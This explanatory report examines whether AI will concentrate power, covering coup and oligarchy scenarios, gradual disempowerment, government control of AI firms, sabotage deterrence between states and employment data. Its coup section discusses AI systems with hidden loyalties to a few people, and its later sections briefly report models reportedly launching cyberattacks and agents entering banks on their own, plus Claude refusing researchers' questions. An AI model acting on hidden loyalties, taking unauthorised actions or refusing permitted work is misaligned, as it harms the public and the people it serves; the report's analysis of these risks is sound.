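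This scenario requires people to rely on AI advisers that work against their interests. Hadshar accepts that people might stop using obviously biased advisers, but she expects the bias to be less obvious, and events to move too fast for journalists and courts to follow without AI. However, AI could also help millions of people coordinate. Nearly everyone would lose from extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful today, so the opposition would have many potential members.

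Drago and Laine's oil comparison and Hadshar's scenario also differ on ordinary people's standard of living. Drago and Laine expect neglect, whereas Hadshar's voters receive generous benefits and have no say in anything else. Income data could therefore look very good while people were losing political power.

### What money buys in politics

The slow route requires wealth to buy political influence. In a preliminary discussion paper, *Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs*, Naudé (2025) reports a strong correlation between the rise of billionaires and the decline of democracy. There were 2,781 billionaires in 2024, about five times as many as at the start of the century. More than 13 per cent of them were in technology, up from 3 per cent in 2001. Over the past decade, democracy scores fell in the 10 countries with the most billionaires.

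Naudé's correlation is weak evidence that the billionaires caused the decline. He weights the scores by population, so India and China count for far more than the other eight countries. Two trends that move steadily over the same decade will also correlate even if they are unrelated. Germany and Canada have many billionaires and stable democracies. Naudé suggests this is because their fortunes come mostly from older industries, while owners of digital platforms can also influence what people see and believe. His explanation is plausible, but two countries are too few to test it.

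Acemoglu's slides include a model of how a rich elite can remain powerful in a democracy. It is about landowners who want to hold down wages, but it applies to other small groups too. The elite has M members, and each unit of money they spend on politics buys φ units of power. Democracy gives the citizens η extra units. In the basic version, each member of the elite responds by spending more:

Extra spending per member = η/(φM)

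Suppose democracy gives the citizens 100 extra units of political power, and the elite has five members who can buy 10 units for each million dollars they spend. Each member then spends $2 million more than under a dictatorship. Together they buy 100 units, which cancels out the citizens' advantage, so the elite gets its way just as often as before.

The elite wins more often if it has more at stake, has fewer members, or can buy more power with its money. AI could change all three in the elite's favour. But the elite wins less often in a democracy than under a dictatorship if the law makes money less effective there, for example by limiting what it can buy. Democracy can also become permanent if it gives citizens a large enough advantage. Acemoglu cites his 2013 research with three colleagues, which found that democracies collect more tax but reduce inequality little or not at all. Political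 spending by the rich could explain this, but so could middle-class voters who direct the benefits to themselves.

AI companies and their investors have begun spending money on American elections. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million for the 2026 midterms. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

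These sums are small for the industry. A hundred million dollars is less than 1 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI expected for 2025, so AI companies could spend far more if they thought it would work. The spending shows that they want influence, but not how much they gain. They are also funding opposing sides, whereas the members of Acemoglu's elite all want the same policy.

### Losing power suddenly

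A coup could take power from people who still have jobs and pay most of the taxes. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), is about the danger that a small group will use AI to seize a state. The danger comes from three conditions: the group has more capable AI than anyone else, the systems are loyal to one person or a few people instead of the law, and AI can do the work that used to require human cooperation.

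Coup plotters today struggle to get people to cooperate. Soldiers and officials can refuse, warn somebody or do the job badly, which is one reason coups almost never happen in mature democracies.

Each condition is less dangerous without the others. Systems that are loyal to a president can't do much if people still make up nearly all of the army. A company with exclusive access to the best AI may have no way to command weapons. According to 80,000 Hours, unreliable AI could also deter plotters, since it might turn on them. A group that seized the country would then have to keep control of it, which is a separate problem.

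Mass unemployment would make a coup easier, because people who can no longer strike or withhold taxes have fewer ways to punish whoever has seized power. A coup could also happen without it.

Some safeguards against one group could help another. Hadshar told Qureshi that checking AI systems for hidden loyalties would make it harder for a company to stage a coup. But the same checks would stop a well-intentioned company from adding a way to switch off its systems if the government misused them.

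### Power that nobody holds

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a future in which ordinary people lose power without any oligarch gaining it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to function. For example, a company that treats everyone badly loses its workers and customers. Once AI systems do the work and make most of the decisions, these institutions could keep growing while doing less and less for any human.

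Suppose two banks use AI to approve loans. One has managers who check every decision, and the other lets the AI decide by itself. The second bank is faster and cheaper, so the first gives up its checks. Governments face similar pressure if their rivals make military or economic decisions more quickly. People can lose control this way without anyone planning a coup or any AI system rebelling. At first they don't intervene because they would fall behind their rivals, and later they no longer understand the system well enough to try.

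The owners could lose control in the same way as everyone else. A family might legally own a company worth trillions and be free to replace its management, but it would depend on the company's own AI for advice, and going against that advice might be ruinous. This outcome differs from the oligarchy that Hadshar describes, although wages and tax revenues might change in the same way at first.

The argument depends heavily on competition. A company with no competitors could keep its managers and accept the delay, and a government with no rivals could do the same with its officials. Breaking up concentrated power might therefore make it harder for a few people to rule, but also make it more likely that humans lose control altogether. Competitors could agree on rules that keep people in charge, but each would have to trust the others to follow them.

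### Other reasons why democracies arose

If rulers shared power for reasons other than their need for workers and soldiers, losing that need would matter less. Acemoglu rejects the idea that societies become democratic as they grow wiser, because most democracies arose amid conflict. He takes two rival theories more seriously.

Oded Galor and Omer Moav suggested in 2008 that elites may have extended the vote as part of a profitable investment in workers' skills. This theory is no more reassuring about AI than the theory of revolt, because an educated workforce earns the elite nothing once machines can do every job.

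Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that the elite was divided and some of its members gained from giving more people the vote. When only a few people can vote, politicians can win them over with personal favours, which hurts everyone who doesn't receive any. A much larger electorate gives politicians more reason to offer things that benefit everyone, such as clean water. That incentive doesn't depend on voters having jobs. The owners of five AI companies might prefer an elected government for the same reason, if the alternative was a ruler who gave all the favours to one of their competitors.

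## The view that governments and rival states will prevent a single winner

If AI companies preferred an elected government to a competitor's dictatorship, they would be relying on that government to stay stronger than any of them. Many people expect it to. They think no company can dominate its own country, because the government controls the army, the courts, the electricity grid and chip exports. They also think no country can dominate the world, because its rivals would stop it. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, every government might control its own companies while one government overpowered the rest.

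### What a government can do to a company

A company's wealth is mostly shares, patents and contracts, which are worth little if courts stop enforcing them. Its data centres are at known addresses and need electricity and building permits. A company that wanted to overpower its government would have to do so before the government used any of this against it.

The US government showed in June 2026 how fast it can act. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to keep its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, and it restored them after the government lifted the order on 30 June.

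Chip makers face similar limits. Nvidia can sell China nothing better than its second-tier H200, and only under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese customers' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where they had been able to rent computing power.

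### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most serious conflict of 2026 between a government and an AI developer was about military use. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk.

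The Pentagon made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both uses. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one law for violating the company's constitutional rights. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during a real operation. The majority thought this was enough to make the decision reasonable, even if Anthropic meant no harm.

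Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its systems.

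The ban hasn't stopped Anthropic from growing. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, while its annual revenue, estimated from current sales, rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, which Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* describes as the largest sum ever raised in a stock market listing. Anthropic says the ban has cost it billions of dollars in business, but no court has confirmed that figure. A large developer can evidently survive without military contracts, but it would find it much harder to survive without permission to sell its models, which the June order briefly took away.

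### Promises, investigations and new offices

The government has been much less forceful about how companies build and test their models. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). They promised internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee it all, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

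The accord does now have deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices and can compel companies to answer its questions. The day after the accord, it confirmed that it was investigating the AI industry. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), in October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information, each more than 50 pages long, and then ordered Anthropic executives to testify. By early November it had taken no formal action against either company. Anthropic told investors that the investigation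 might force it to change the design of its models.

In the United States, a company that won over the president would still have to deal with state prosecutors. California has sued OpenAI over reports that its models carried out cyberattacks by themselves, and Arizona has begun a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies over AI agents that may have got into banks, according to 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*.

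Two new federal bodies have less clear purposes. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) reports that in October Trump chose Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. The Justice Department created its own task force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that its job is to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. This task force therefore protects AI companies as much as it restrains them.

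### Control, dependence or merger

These events are good evidence that the American government can still control a single company. It took two products off the market with one order, and Anthropic responded to the Pentagon by going to court. But the government has used this power mainly to decide who may buy or use AI, and what happens inside the companies still depends mostly on their own promises.

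The US military also depends to some extent on Anthropic's models. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites reports that US forces used Claude in the January operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The blog Freedom Bunker, in *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. The appeals court's reasoning depends on the same problem, since an army that fights with a company's model gives the company some say in what the army does.

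The Pentagon solved this by using other suppliers. By 1 May it had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies for its classified systems. So the Pentagon depends on the industry much more than on any one developer. If all eight suppliers insisted on the same limits, they would be harder to replace, but they are competing for its contracts.

The kind of merger Carvalho describes, in which the leading companies become part of the security state, would need the companies and the government to act as one. The classified contracts and the choice of an intelligence chief to lead the new Force are steps in that direction. But the two sides are still suing and investigating each other, and Engadget expects the Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, to investigate the companies' dealings with the administration.

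Any merger would probably be on the government's terms, because every other developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials warned the appeals court about this. They said the ruling lets any administration punish a company that falls out of favour, and that developers can't maintain safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any it dislikes.

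The judge in California found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. A president who can do that to a developer might also be able to demand AI systems that obey him personally, one of the conditions for the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about. Evidence that companies can't overpower the American government therefore does little to reassure anyone who fears that the single winner will be a government, or the person in charge of one, an outcome that other states would have to prevent.

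### Why rivals join forces

According to balance-of-power theory, states tend to unite against whichever of them becomes too strong. Suppose three countries have military strengths of 40, 35 and 25. The strongest could defeat either of the others alone, but the other two have 60 between them. The weakest has a reason to help the second country even if it dislikes that country, because a conqueror that absorbed the second would have a strength of 75.

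Rival states can fail to stop the strongest country in several ways. It may become stronger than all the others combined, or win before they react. The others may also each hope that another will do the fighting. European powers needed several coalitions and more than 20 years to defeat revolutionary and Napoleonic France. In ancient China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another.

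Nuclear weapons make balancing easier because a weaker state only needs enough missiles that would survive an attack, rather than forces that match a stronger state's. For one country to win, its AI would have to find or disable those missiles, or shoot down nearly all of them. One of the main disagreements between experts is whether AI could do this.

### What three camps assume

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Automated research would keep widening its lead in AI, and its new weapons would let it disarm everyone else easily. Supporters of the extinction doctrine largely agree about the speed and power of AI but expect people to lose control of it. According to the replacement doctrine,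 AI will take over some or most human work without producing a weapon that lets one country defeat all the others.

| Doctrine | Can one actor disarm the rest? | Can people control the AI? | Consequence for a balance between states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dominance | Yes, and perhaps within years | Yes | It ends when the leader is far enough ahead |
| Extinction | An AI system could | No | It is no protection unless states stop development together |
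| Replacement | No | Mostly yes | It survives, though some states become richer |

Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between these positions. The table's last column, which is inferred from the other two, shows that people who expect rival states to prevent a single winner usually prefer the replacement doctrine because a country that is only richer than its rivals still has to fear their missiles.

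The dominance doctrine also has a gap because, as Amadori and colleagues point out, it's unclear whether a state that won the race could remain internally stable.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that superintelligence could give one state a monopoly of power, but argue that rivals would foresee this and sabotage that state's project before it succeeded. If every state expects sabotage, no state has much to gain from trying for a monopoly. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

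A state could start with covert sabotage. Its spies would find out what a rival was building, and hackers or bribed employees could then damage the training process so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, the state could openly attack the power stations or cooling systems of the rival's data centres. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centres or threaten something else the rival valued. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance and to build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

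A threat of this kind works only if a state can see what its rival is doing. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold questions whether states can do this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Satellite photographs of data centres don't show improvements in algorithms, and DeepSeek's success surprised people who had been counting chips. A state that misses signs of its rival's progress lets the rival win, and one that mistakenly sees such signs may start a needless conflict.

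In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to the critics that states don't need perfect information. AI companies are poorly protected against espionage, and a serious attempt at superintelligence would need a lot of computing power and many people would know about it. This is a reasonable answer for now, but it relies on poor security, which developers and governments have strong reasons to improve.

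The critics also doubt that states could agree on a red line. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that progress towards superintelligence has no threshold as clear as a nuclear missile hitting a city. Hendrycks and his co-authors would draw the line at "intelligence recursion", the point at which AI systems do AI research by themselves. They add that deterrence has often worked with vague thresholds, and that governments could make this one clearer by discussing it. But developers hand over research to AI one task at a time, so a rival may find that they have already crossed the line.

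Speed makes both problems worse. Suppose a rival's spies take two months to notice that a project has automated its research, and the rival's government takes another three to decide on a cyberattack and prepare it. If the project needs a year to reach superintelligence, that leaves seven months for the attack, but if it needs only four months, the attack comes a month late. The proposal addresses this by making the threat early, when a state is preparing to automate its research. That gives the saboteurs more time, but it means attacking a project when its purpose is least certain.

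Even a successful attack might only delay a rival. A state that loses a training run can start another, perhaps in a better-protected building. The other side would then have to attack again, and each attack on a nuclear power risks a war.

Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. In a November 2026 essay quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote that it's hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. That fear, which belongs to the extinction doctrine, gives states another reason to stop each other's projects, since a rival's mistake could be as dangerous as its success.

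### When a declining state attacks

The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why two states may fight even if they know that a peaceful deal would leave them both better off. One of his explanations is a commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival well later, but nothing forces it to keep the promise once it is strong.

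Suppose two states divide something worth 1 each year, such as territory or influence. If they fight, the winner keeps all of it permanently. The declining state would win a war today with probability p₁ and a war next year or later with probability p₂. War costs it c. It values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, so receiving 1 every year forever is worth 1/(1 − δ). It attacks now if

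p₁/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ[p₂/(1 − δ) − c]

The left side is what the declining state can expect from a war today, and the right side is the most it can expect from peace. The 1 is the whole prize, which the rising state can give up this year. From next year on, the rising state has no reason to offer more than the declining state could get by fighting then.

Suppose p₁ is 0.6, δ is 0.9 and c is 1. War today is then worth 0.6/0.1 − 1 = 5. If p₂ is 0.1, peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × (1 − 1) = 1, so the declining state attacks. If p₂ is 0.55, peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × (5.5 − 1) = 5.05, slightly more than war, so it doesn't attack.

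| Chance of winning from next year (p₂) | Value of war now | Most that peace can be worth | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 5 | 1 | Attack |
| 0.30 | 5 | 2.8 | Attack |
| 0.50 | 5 | 4.6 | Attack |
| 0.55 | 5 | 5.05 | Peace |

A rapid shift in power can be enough to cause war, even if the declining state is neither angry nor mistaken and the rising state has no hostile plans. If the declining state's chance of winning a war fell from 0.6 to 0.1 in ten yearly steps of 0.05, the rising state could offer it enough to keep the peace at every step. The same fall in a single year would lead to war, even though the declining state would end up no weaker.

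The prospect of a very destructive war can still deter the attack. The declining state never has to fight later, so the worst it can get from peace is the whole prize this year and nothing afterwards, which is worth 1. In the example with p₂ at 0.1, it keeps the peace if war would do it damage worth 5 or more, half the value of owning everything forever. A nuclear war would probably do more damage than that. Cyberattacks and strikes on a few data centres look much less damaging to the attacker, which makes them more tempting, although they could lead to a nuclear war.

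Growth of the kind Davidson describes could, within a year or two, reduce a follower's chances of winning a war against the leader. This is a problem for the view that rivals will keep a fast-growing leader in check peacefully. Followers might well prevent a single winner, but by attacking while they still could. If the leader won, the war would end the balance of power that the followers were trying to preserve.

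Sabotage could make war less likely if it kept the declining state's later chance of winning a war (p₂) close to its current chance (p₁). If sabotage only delayed the decline by a year, the state would face the same decision about whether to go to war a year later.

Aschenbrenner's plan also has the commitment problem. As Amadori and colleagues quote him, the United States should offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the spread of the technology. But by then China couldn't do much if the United States broke its promise. The deal would be more credible if China received something early that the United States couldn't take back, such as enough computing power to defend itself, but that would also reduce the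 American lead.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel between the United States and China (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

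Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed never to launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a more general account, saying Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA notes that the agreement Bessent described wasn't in any written statement. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they still have to decide which operations count as major.

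An unwritten promise that nobody can check is weak evidence of restraint. It may still be useful, because the commanders of two nuclear powers share an interest in not letting a faulty machine start a war. A working communication channel could also help a government tell whether a suspicious event was an accident or an attack, which would make false alarms less dangerous.

But the understanding covers how the two countries use AI in war, while the commitment problem comes from how fast one of them pulls ahead. They are still competing openly for that lead. The new American chip restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that American developers had to keep their lead. He also said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and was probably many years behind. If he is right, the restrictions slow China down now and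 give it a stronger reason to stop depending on American suppliers.

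## Is the middle class being squeezed, and is AI a cause?

The argument that AI will concentrate wealth and power starts with ordinary pay, on which there are already statistics. "Squeezed" can mean that fewer households have middle incomes, that those households get a smaller share of total income, that their costs rise faster than their pay, or that their jobs are less secure. Each can happen without the others. For example, if a third of middle-class families became rich and the rest stayed as they were, the middle class would shrink although nobody was worse off.

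### Where the middle went

Pew Research Center's *The State of the American Middle Class* (2024) defines a middle-income household as one whose income, adjusted for household size, is between two thirds and double the national median. In 2022 that was about $61,000 to $183,000 for a household of three. The medians in the table are also for households of three, in 2023 dollars.

| | Lower tier | Middle tier | Upper tier |
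| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of people, 1971 | 27% | 61% | 11% |
| Share of people, 2023 | 30% | 51% | 19% |
| Share of household income, 1970 | 10% | 62% | 29% |
| Share of household income, 2022 | 8% | 43% | 48% |
| Median income, 1970 | $22,800 | $66,400 | $144,100 |
| Median income, 2022 | $35,300 | $106,100 | $256,900 |

Out of every 100 Americans, 10 fewer are in the middle tier than in 1971, while 8 more are in the upper tier and 3 more in the lower (the mismatch is due to rounding). Nearly three quarters of the net movement was upwards. In Pew's earlier count of adults alone, reported by Vision Monday, the middle tier's share fell 11 points between 1971 and 2021, while the upper tier gained 7 and the lower tier gained 4. These are net changes across two generations and don't track particular families, many of which must have moved in the opposite direction.

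The middle tier's share of income fell by 19 points, about half of that because the tier has fewer people. If the 51 per cent of people still in the tier had kept the old ratio of income share to population share, they would have received about 52 per cent of income. The other nine points were lost because middle incomes grew more slowly than the average.

The upper tier's income per member stayed at roughly two and a half times the national average, so its share grew mainly because more people joined it. Many of its members live on salaries. According to Pew, more than a third of workers in computing, engineering, management and finance occupations are in upper-income households. This differs from the second step of the argument, in which income moves to a few owners. Pew's survey isn't suited to finding those owners, because a random sample of 60,000 households contains about 600 from the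 richest 1 per cent and about six from the richest hundredth of 1 per cent.

The labour share could have stayed level throughout, because a manager's salary counts as income from work, however large. Most income in developed countries still goes to labour, according to Trammell and Patel's figures.

### Costs and security

After inflation, Pew's figures show the median income of middle-tier households rising by 60 per cent in 52 years, or about 0.9 per cent a year. On average, then, costs haven't risen faster than household income. But a household's income can rise because a second adult starts work, and an average price index doesn't show how costs differ between households. Suppose two families earn the same and their pay rises by 30 per cent, while rents rise by 60 per cent and other prices by 7 per cent. If one family used to spend a quarter of its pay on rent, it has 20 per cent more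 left for everything else and can buy more than before, but if the other used to spend half, it has the same amount left and can buy less. Pew can't adjust its long series for local living costs, so it would put both families in the same tier.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 in the payroll records of a large group of American firms. Employed people are more likely to keep their jobs, but it is harder for others to get hired. Separations include resignations, so they may have fallen partly because people are afraid to quit.

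The people trying to enter the middle class are mostly young. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures showing that 5.6 per cent of recent graduates were unemployed in the second quarter of 2026 and 42 per cent were underemployed, meaning they worked in jobs that don't normally require a degree. The unemployment rate for all workers was 4.1 per cent in June, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

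Generative AI can't have caused the long decline of the middle tier. The tier shrank in every decade from 1971 to 2011 and then held steady for ten years, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. Pew's latest figures are for incomes in that year. Earlier kinds of automation may have contributed to the decline, but any effect of generative AI would show up only in data from after 2022, and so far most of that evidence is about young workers.

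### A gap among the youngest workers

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at Stanford used records from ADP, which runs other firms' payrolls. Their main sample is the firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, using ratings made with GPT-4.

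Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10 per cent. This left employment in the exposed groups 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Nearly all of it comes from firms hiring fewer young people, since young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than others to leave or lose their jobs.

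Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment among people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the whole gap among young workers, the missing jobs would therefore come to little more than 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample.

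The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands a task over to the model or works on it with the model's help. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. It didn't fall in the same way where people mostly use the model as an aid, although this result is less clear in more recent usage data. A general slump in office work wouldn't obviously produce this difference.

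Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured a causal effect, and some of their own checks weaken the case for one. In one comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for how many workers in each occupation have degrees reduced the gap to 9 points. Which estimate is better depends on why jobs for graduates did badly. If the pandemic disrupted students' education and left them less well prepared, the control removes a distortion. But AI may be good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect.

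The gap is also much smaller in a national Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP records. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs did better than others in the national survey. ADP's records overrepresent large firms, so some young people who weren't hired there may have found similar work elsewhere.

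A third difficulty is that exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic. Their relative position improved by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and then fell by 30. The fall had undone the boom by late 2022. The remaining 17 points came afterwards, so a return to normal can't explain them.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

A firm that hires a beginner is partly buying the experienced worker she will become. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that working from home has made this a worse investment, because a beginner at home learns more slowly and takes more effort to supervise. In their model, the value of a junior worker to the firm is

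V_J = (n − w + λV_S)/(r + λ + δ)

Here n is what a junior worker adds to output now, minus the time senior staff spend on her, and w is her wage. λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, V_S is the value of a senior worker, r is the interest rate, and δ is the rate at which juniors leave.

Suppose a junior costs the firm 10 more a year than she produces, a senior is worth 100, r is 0.05 and δ is 0.15. If juniors take five years on average to become seniors, λ is 0.2 and she is worth (−10 + 20)/0.4 = 25. If they take ten years, λ is 0.1 and she is worth nothing, so the firm has no reason to hire her. AI could have the same effect by lowering n. If it took over so many of her tasks that she cost the firm 20 more a year than she produced, she would be worth nothing even if juniors still became seniors in five years on average. Both explanations therefore predict fewer junior hires.

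Remote work and AI should affect many of the same jobs. Financial analysts and programmers can work from home and use AI, while electricians and janitors can do little of either. Across occupations, the rank correlation between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI is 0.77, where 1 would mean that both rank occupations in the same order. A researcher who looks only at AI will therefore attribute some of the effect of remote work to AI.

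Lambert and Schindler tried to separate the effects of AI and remote work using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Fortune (2026) reports that they found the junior share of new hires is about 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in each of the four countries. AI and remote work predict the fall about equally well when each is analysed separately. A difference of two standard deviations in exposure to either is associated with a drop of 4 to 5 points in the junior share by 2025. When they included both in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often couldn't be distinguished from zero.

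They then found that firms and regions that had actually advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors than similar ones that had not. Their paper also cites an estimate by Emanuel and colleagues that remote work explains 64 per cent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since 2019.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the calculation as closely as they could on the ADP records and got a different answer. AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share of new hires after they allowed for remote work. In their own comparison of employment, controlling for remote work only reduced the 18-point gap to about 15. They also found slower growth for young people in exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists, which remote work doesn't explain. But the two teams define a junior worker differently, one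 by role and the other by age, and Lambert and Schindler's data come from online profiles and advertisements instead of payrolls. Until someone tests both definitions on the same records, it's hard to say who is right.

The effects of remote work and AI may not be separable. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming suggests that remote work broke junior office jobs into routine tasks that a machine could read. If a firm first reorganises a job for remote workers and then gives the pieces to an AI model, both changes were needed, so assigning a percentage of the effect to each would not mean much.

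### Which came first

| Date | What happened in the United States |
| --- | --- |
| 1971 to 2011 | The middle tier shrinks in every decade |
| 2011 to 2021 | The middle tier holds steady |
| Early 2021 | Recent graduates again have higher unemployment than other workers, and the difference starts to grow |
| Early 2022 | The junior share of new hires starts to fall |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
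| September 2023 | 3.7% of firms report using AI |
| July 2025 | The gap for young workers in exposed jobs is 15% |
| June 2026 | The gap is 19% |
| July 2026 | About 22% of firms report using AI |

The figures for firms come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Employ America uses the first figure to argue that AI arrived too late to explain recent graduates' troubles, which began years earlier. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes that the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, so the last figure isn't strictly comparable with the first.

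AI clearly didn't start the decline in junior hiring, which had begun by early 2022, when hardly any employer was thinking about language models. But it could be why the decline has lasted so long. Employees often use chatbots at work before their firm officially adopts any, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which close to half of American workers use AI. A firm that expects AI to do its junior work next year may also stop hiring juniors now.

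### Graduates in the summer of 2026

Unemployment among recent college graduates didn't spike in the summer of 2026, which is evidence against the idea that AI is shutting them out of work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August to compare recent graduates with those of earlier summers and with two other groups, older graduates and young people without a degree. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't rise significantly relative to either group. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added almost two points to the rate, but that measure hadn't risen significantly either. Reporter.gr, citing the Washington Post, puts the rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 at 7.3 per cent, higher than the summer before but within the normal range.

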